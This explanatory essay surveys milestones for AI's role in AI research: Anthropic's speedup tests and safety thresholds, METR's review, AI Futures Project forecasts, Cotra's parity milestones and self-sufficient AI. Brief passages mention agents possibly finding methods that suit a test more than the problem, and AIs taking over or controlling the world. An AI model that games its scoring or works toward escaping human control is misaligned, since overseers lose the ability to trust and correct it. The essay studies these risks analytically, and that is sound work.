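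Favaro and Clark usefully compare AI's progress in research to an employee's career. A new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. Favaro and Clark conclude that Claude is already excellent at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still has large gaps in its judgement about what to aim for.

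Anthropic has a standard test for the first of these. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left, so real training runs wouldn't speed up nearly as much. The comparisons between models, and with the researcher, are sounder because everyone started from the same code.

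#### Agents that designed their own experiments

In another project, Claude agents had to find out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap a method recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that got the strong model to 70% would have recovered half the gap.

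Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people worked. The computing cost about $18,000, or only $22.50 an hour. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which were arguably the hardest parts. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. One possible reason is that 800 hours of attempts against a fixed score gave the agents many chances to find methods that suited the test more than the problem.

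#### Choosing the next step

Judgement is harder to test, because nobody knows how the choice not taken would have turned out. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken what proved to be a detour. It gave Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

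This is much weaker evidence than it looks, as Anthropic partly acknowledges. The researcher had gone wrong in all 129 of those cases. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If weak and strong moves were equally common, a model whose suggestions were preferred to 64% of the weak moves and 20% of the strong ones would be preferred about 42% of the time overall. The judge could also see how the researcher's move had turned out, while the model's suggestion had never been tried.

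The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments and evaluated by the same kind of judge. But with 129 cases, each figure can easily be off by four points by chance.

Testing outside Anthropic suggests that a model can do well on set tasks and still not be a good employee. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

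#### Does the human part matter most?

Favaro and Clark of Anthropic consider the objection that progress depends mainly on choosing problems, so automating everything else would achieve little. They answer that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, they argue, comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude is good at.

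It seems that research could speed up a great deal while people still choose its direction, but the time this takes would limit the speedup. If choosing directions were 5% of the work and AI made the other 95% instantaneous, research would go at most 20 times as fast. If it were 20% of the work, the limit would be five times.

Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

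### From a share of the work to a speed

AI's share of the work can also grow without AI replacing any human effort. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, and nobody would have spent that long on them. Such work improves a company's products and raises AI's share of the total, but it may do little to speed up development of the next model.

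A different scale avoids this problem by rating AI by how much it speeds up research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration as help that is as useful to an AI company as having its employees work five times faster. By this definition, four years of low-priority repairs would count only as much as they helped the company build more powerful AI. The definition covers only labour, so a shortage of computing power could still keep AI progress from speeding up fivefold.

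People disagree most about how gains in labour convert into progress. In a March 2026 survey about Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. Anthropic thought that doubling its overall rate of progress this way would take roughly ten times that benefit, or about a fortyfold speedup of its staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this and guesses that a speedup of about five would be enough. If the staff were right about the factor of four, Anthropic was far from doubling its progress by its own estimate but close to it by Redwood's.

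The factor of four is shaky, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

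### Safety thresholds

A company that ties safety rules to AI's role in research needs a yes-or-no test for when those rules apply. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, has two thresholds for this, one for automating research and one for accelerating it.

#### The automation threshold

The automation threshold concerns whether a model can fully automate the activities needed for R&D in important fields. Anthropic uses AI research as an early indicator for the other fields. If Anthropic were no longer confident that a model was below the threshold, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive.

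In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was not at this point or very close to it. The model had scored near the top on most of the company's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that such a survey can establish little.

The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have chosen this answer whether they each put the chance at 45% or at zero, but only the estimates of zero would support a claim that the risk is very low.

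Five of the 16 originally gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them privately and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted this person as a no. METR had no reason to think that anyone applied strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was concerned that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic didn't question anyone who had given a reassuring answer.

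The survey's wording may have pushed respondents in the same direction. They read at the start that their answers would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which no one credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. This is good evidence about an old model, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to release a new one. METR's conclusion also doesn't extend to Mythos Preview, which was more capable.

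METR suggested three simple changes: ask more people, use neutral wording, and let respondents answer "<1%" or give any percentage. Surveys are worth improving because, as METR (2026) has argued elsewhere, they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise very hard to study. These changes would not fix the worst problem with surveys, which is that people are bad at answering complex quantitative questions.

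METR's more basic objection to the threshold was that research could become enormously faster without being fully automated. AI might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. In Epoch AI's terms, a company might have nearly every task at AL4 and still be below a threshold that requires AL5.

#### The acceleration threshold

A threshold for acceleration covers that case, and estimates of the speedup changed quickly in 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) says Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not twice as fast. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, it put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more. METR's estimate of a doubling followed in November. Cotra's own reading, based on comparing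 METR's assessment with Anthropic's policy, was that the company seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

The evidence for the doubling is much better than a survey of 16 people, but it isn't strong enough to settle a borderline case. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks on it, examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. Adding models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. METR noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might not have been sure.

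The cause of an acceleration matters as well as its size. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If progress had doubled and AI was responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only about 1.8 times as fast. A rule that takes effect when progress doubles for any reason would then apply, but not one that requires AI alone to double it.

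Anthropic watches for acceleration partly through the Epoch Capabilities Index. Earlier in the year, it attributed an upward bend in the trend for its models to human research. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* point out that the trend reflects the work that went into building a model, not what that model will later contribute. A rule based on the trend would therefore react at least one model too late.

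Outsiders have even less evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Independent reviewers can help, but someone has to invite them. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not used it.

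#### Limits based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more measurable kind of limit, based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. Each company would promise not to cross a given limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. For Kaplan, the aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

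A limit on loss wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of whether Claude "leads" a task. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could keep its models' loss just short of the limit and use this stage to make them much better at AI research.

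## Milestones used in AI forecasts

A forecaster who predicts AGI by 2030 needs a way to tell in 2030 whether the prediction came true. Metaculus's two questions about general AI replace the label with lists of tests. To count as "weakly general", one system must be able to:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, at the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest;
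- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten such exams; and
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified. The same program that plays the game must be able to explain its answers to the maths questions, so a combination of four specialised programs wouldn't count.

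The companion question, on the first "general" system, is stricter. Its Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and sound, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must average 90% on a broad academic test, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Given suitable robot hardware, it must also assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions. Assembling the car is probably the main obstacle, because current AI systems are already very good at exams and programming.

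Metaculus still counted the weaker question as open when it showed the September 2027 estimate, and people disagree about whether it should. Pronouns and school mathematics stopped being hard for language models some time ago, and some of the remaining obstacles are administrative. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, so somebody would have to organise an equivalent test. A model trained on much of the internet has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so even full marks might not count. A strict reader can reply that the limits on training and playing time are meant to test learning, so a system that ignores them has shown less. Both positions are reasonable, although the question was meant to prevent such disagreement.

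### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses a sequence of milestones in which AI takes over AI research and then everything else. The table combines definitions that Cunningham collected with the group's more recent ones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply |
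| Automated coder (AC) | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many agents |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Is ahead of a SAR by twice as much as a SAR is ahead of an automated version of the company's median researcher |
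| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Is much better than the best human at every cognitive task |

AC has largely replaced SC in the group's forecasts and is slightly easier to reach.

The SAR threshold requires a large amount of research capacity. If a company had 1,000 researchers, a SAR would give it 30,000 agents working at 30 times human speed, or as much work as 900,000 people. The SIAR threshold is also numerical, but it requires a scale of research skill with equal steps, and no existing scale of AI ability has them. If the automated median researcher scored 50 on such a scale and the SAR scored 60, the SIAR would have to score 80.

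#### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had been deriving such dates from METR's time horizons, but by August it had added two other methods, because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have. The time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's tasks.

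The AI Futures Project now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speedup in August at a factor of 2, and guessed that AC would correspond to a factor of 20. The method assumes that the speedup minus one keeps doubling, in his estimate every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff implied, the date would be late 2027. (The third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates.)

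The forecasts changed much more in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the group's forecasters now expected a SAR in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues' main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. The most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Among the model's runs that matched this rate, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

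Two weeks later, Tadepalli (2026) raised several objections in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, including that Anthropic may have progressed faster partly because it gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Under one published model, doubling experimental computing power relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli adds that a company would be crazy not to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive.

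A more basic objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but a system could excel at that and still need data from medicine, law or engineering that it can't produce by working on its own code. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often think this step is the slow one, and METR's report gives no evidence against this view. Lifland's group is also uncertain about the later steps. Its model takes one year to go from AC to ASI on Kokotajlo's assumptions. This rises to 1.75 years if the only change is to use Lifland's preferred value for how quickly AI gets better at choosing research directions, according to a comment from the AI Futures Project.

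Other forecasters have given odds for similar milestones. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. Forecasters who use these milestones can say fairly precisely where they disagree, which is a clear improvement on arguing about AGI.

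Forecasters can also grade concrete predictions before the final milestone arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable parts of their scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. But on their reading of METR's report, one measure, AI's contribution to the speed of research, was five months ahead of the scenario by November.

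### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra's milestones, which she set out on Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, apply to a whole sector of work. They depend on what would happen if either the people or the machines disappeared from it. If every farm worker vanished, the tractors would sit in the fields and output would fall by 100%, even though farmers with no machines would also lose well over 90% of their yields. Cotra defines three points on the way from there to a sector that doesn't need people:

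- **Adequacy:** removing the people cuts output by less than 100%. The machines can limp along by themselves.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs slows progress more than removing the people does.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people increases output. Chess is already like this, because a human partner can only get in the computer's way.

Suppose that removing the AIs from a research laboratory would cut its rate of progress by 60%, and removing the people would cut it by 80%. The laboratory has passed adequacy, because the AIs alone would still make a fifth of the usual progress. It hasn't reached parity, because losing the people would slow progress more than losing the AIs. The two cuts add up to 140% because much of the progress depends on people and AIs making each other more productive.

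A year later, removing the AIs might slow progress by 85% and removing the people by 70%. The laboratory would then have reached parity, although it would still lose most of its speed without its staff. Cotra's earlier definition of full automation is much stricter, because it requires that firing all the technical staff slow progress by less than 25%.

The figures also depend on how long the people are gone. Training runs might continue for a weekend after everyone left, then stop because of a fault that no agent could fix. Cotra thought in April that if agents had to do all AI research alone, they would probably get catastrophically stuck within weeks. A laboratory might have most of its tasks at AL4 on Epoch AI's scale and still fall short of adequacy if no work could proceed without a person's approval.

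AC is the same as parity, but for software engineering alone, since the company would rather lose its engineers than its AIs. Lifland and colleagues describe a SAR with a similar comparison, except that the company would have to prefer its AIs alone to the best human researchers in the world working without AI.

Cotra applies the three milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, the factories that make them, the equipment in those factories, and power plants. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years and would effectively give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thought supremacy would follow within a year. Her estimates imply dates of very roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031, and the last step depends on how strong the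 feedback discussed earlier is.

Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027, even though it is harder to reach than parity. Most of the gap between their forecast and Cotra's is a disagreement about the future, not about definitions, though Cotra wrote seven months earlier and hadn't seen METR's report on Anthropic.

Cotra thinks the remaining work for AI production would mainly be deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots. Supremacy in AI production would mean that people were worse than useless in any contest with a physical result, such as mining ore or fighting a war.

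### AI that doesn't need people

In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a single milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. The AIs would have to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips, using robots that they also maintained. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

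Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But the milestone isn't a reliable warning of a takeover. Cotra points out that AIs might firmly control the world while still relying on people for some physical work.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he recalls visiting a university six years earlier to see Starship's wheeled robots deliver lunch to students. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee can't think of any major hardware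 breakthrough they needed.

Lee has three more specific doubts:

- **Bodies.** Robots can dance, but they have trouble picking something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.
- **Scattered tasks.** A machine may do 99% of a job and need a person for the rest. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be at that mine.
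- **Unwritten knowledge.** If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories.

Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their brains than by their bodies. She also expects chip makers to train AI on the unwritten knowledge long before any such test, because demand for chips is high enough to make automating the work profitable. If that training fell short, a generally capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. It might also avoid the need for robots by developing tiny self-replicating machines.

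Her reply about profit is convincing for chip factories and weakens the comparison with lunch deliveries, but it is much less convincing for the mine in Chile. There are many places like the mine, few of them are worth automating for their own sake, and the whole population could eventually fail if it lacked one essential material. General-purpose robots would solve this, but the two disagree about whether such robots will exist in time.

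During the conversation, Cotra suggested a weaker milestone that could be more useful, the minimum number of people an AI population would need. It replaces a distant yes-or-no question with a number that could fall year by year. She thinks thousands might eventually be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks AIs would need tens of millions of people, even if the AIs made all the high-level decisions and directed people through cameras and earpieces.

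### Transformative AI and PASTA

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted a term that didn't depend on how AI systems work internally. A single superintelligence could meet this definition, and so could a thousand less intelligent programs that each automated one industry.

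In 2021 Karnofsky described a more specific way this could happen, which he called PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Cunningham quotes his remark that it could be "either a single system or a collection of systems". It doesn't have to be conscious, resemble a person or be good at tasks that aren't needed for science.

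Transformative AI is defined by its effects and PASTA by what it can do, so the two could arrive years apart. If a company built PASTA but a government allowed it to work only on approved projects, PASTA would exist without having transformed society. Conversely, AI that replaced most office workers but discovered nothing might change society enough to be transformative.

Deciding whether a change is "comparable to the industrial revolution" takes a good deal of judgement. Economists have proposed numerical thresholds for a sharp acceleration in growth. William Nordhaus used a growth rate above 20% a year as the mark of an economic singularity. Tom Davidson called growth in world output above 30% a year "explosive", a rate at which the world economy would double in less than three years. Anyone can check whether growth has passed these thresholds, but only after the change is well under way.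 The thresholds would also miss cases where AI did enormous harm without raising growth, which could happen.

### Telling when a milestone has arrived

The milestones differ in whether anyone can observe them, whether assessing them requires a judgement about what would happen if things were otherwise, and whether several systems can meet them together.

| Milestone | Can an outsider observe it? | Does it need a counterfactual? | Can a collection of systems meet it? |
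|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions | Yes, if someone runs the tests | No | No, only one unified system |
| AC and SAR | Only indirectly | Yes: the company without its staff, or without its AIs | Yes |
| TED-AI and ASI | Partly, by testing many tasks | No | Yes for TED-AI, unclear for ASI |
| Adequacy, parity, supremacy | Adequacy hardly at all | Yes: the sector without people, or without AIs | Yes |
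| Self-sufficient AI | Partly, by counting the people still needed | Yes: a world without people | Yes, by definition |
| PASTA | Partly, while people still do some of the work | Usually | Yes, by definition |
| Transformative AI | Yes, but late | Only to show that AI was the cause | Yes |

Most of the milestones that matter for self-improving AI depend on what would happen in a hypothetical situation, such as a company firing its human researchers, and no company will do that as a test. Cotra says we probably won't know when AI research first reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could only just manage it.

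The easiest substitute for measuring AI's speedup directly is to ask researchers what they would give up to keep using it. According to Tadepalli, OpenAI did this, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast. By the same calculation, if AI made everyone seven times as fast, as some estimates of Anthropic's acceleration assumed, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models.

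These answers suggest that OpenAI was a long way from parity. They don't measure parity exactly, though, because the alternative to losing staff was using an older model rather than working without AI. Someone who would give up 40% of the team to avoid going back to GPT-5.2 would presumably give up more to avoid having no AI.

A company could also run a small trial. It could give a group of agents a research problem, a fixed budget and two months without human involvement, and give the same problem and budget to researchers working without AI. If the agents got further, that would be evidence of parity for problems of that kind. It would be weaker evidence about the whole company, where agents would also have to choose the problems and keep the computers running. Leaving agents alone for two months also carries risks.

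The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the leading companies agreed to pause in March 2027 and no SAR had arrived by December, the November forecast wouldn't have been wrong. The assumption is sensible for someone deciding whether a pause is necessary, but it makes the forecasts harder to score.

Allowing for collections of systems matters because a company could automate its research with fifty specialised models that pass work to one another, none of which can do much alone. The Metaculus rule about unity would exclude such a collection. Although that rule makes sense for general intelligence, it makes very little sense for someone interested in what AI is about to do.

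### The dispute over whether AGI exists

Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met the definition in OpenAI's charter. Cotra disagreed, because Opus 4.5 couldn't do some useful things that people can, such as running a profitable vending machine. She attributed its failures on long, open-ended projects partly to poor long-term memory and an inability to learn on the job. But she didn't find the argument very interesting, and wrote that in the era of language models the term "AGI" "practically begs to be watered down".

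The same argument resumed in September, with a much better model, when Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, or more or less had. In October, the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of nine predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI and asks how anyone will grade the prediction. If AGI is what Huang announced, the prediction had come true before Benaich published it. If AGI has to run a vending machine at a profit, the prediction can be tested. If AGI has to do everything a person can, the prediction may be badly wrong.

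Benaich graded his ten predictions from the year before as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. He normally counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met, not just the easiest. This rule can't be applied to a prediction that has no conditions. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 had a milder form of this problem. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but had to state it more precisely before anyone could prove it true or false.

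Lee contrasts Benaich's "AGI 2027" with a forecast by LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050. Some of the 23-year gap must come from different expectations about AI, and some from the timing of LEAP's survey, which closed in May, before a summer of striking results. Some may also come from different definitions of AGI, but nobody can work out how much because Benaich didn't define the term.

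The term AGI can also hide a far more important disagreement about what AI will soon be able to do. Cotra denies that we have AGI, but she thinks we will more likely than not have self-sufficient AI within ten years. She bets that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast absolutely crazy. Sorting forecasters by whether they think AGI has arrived would put her among the sceptics despite her forecast.
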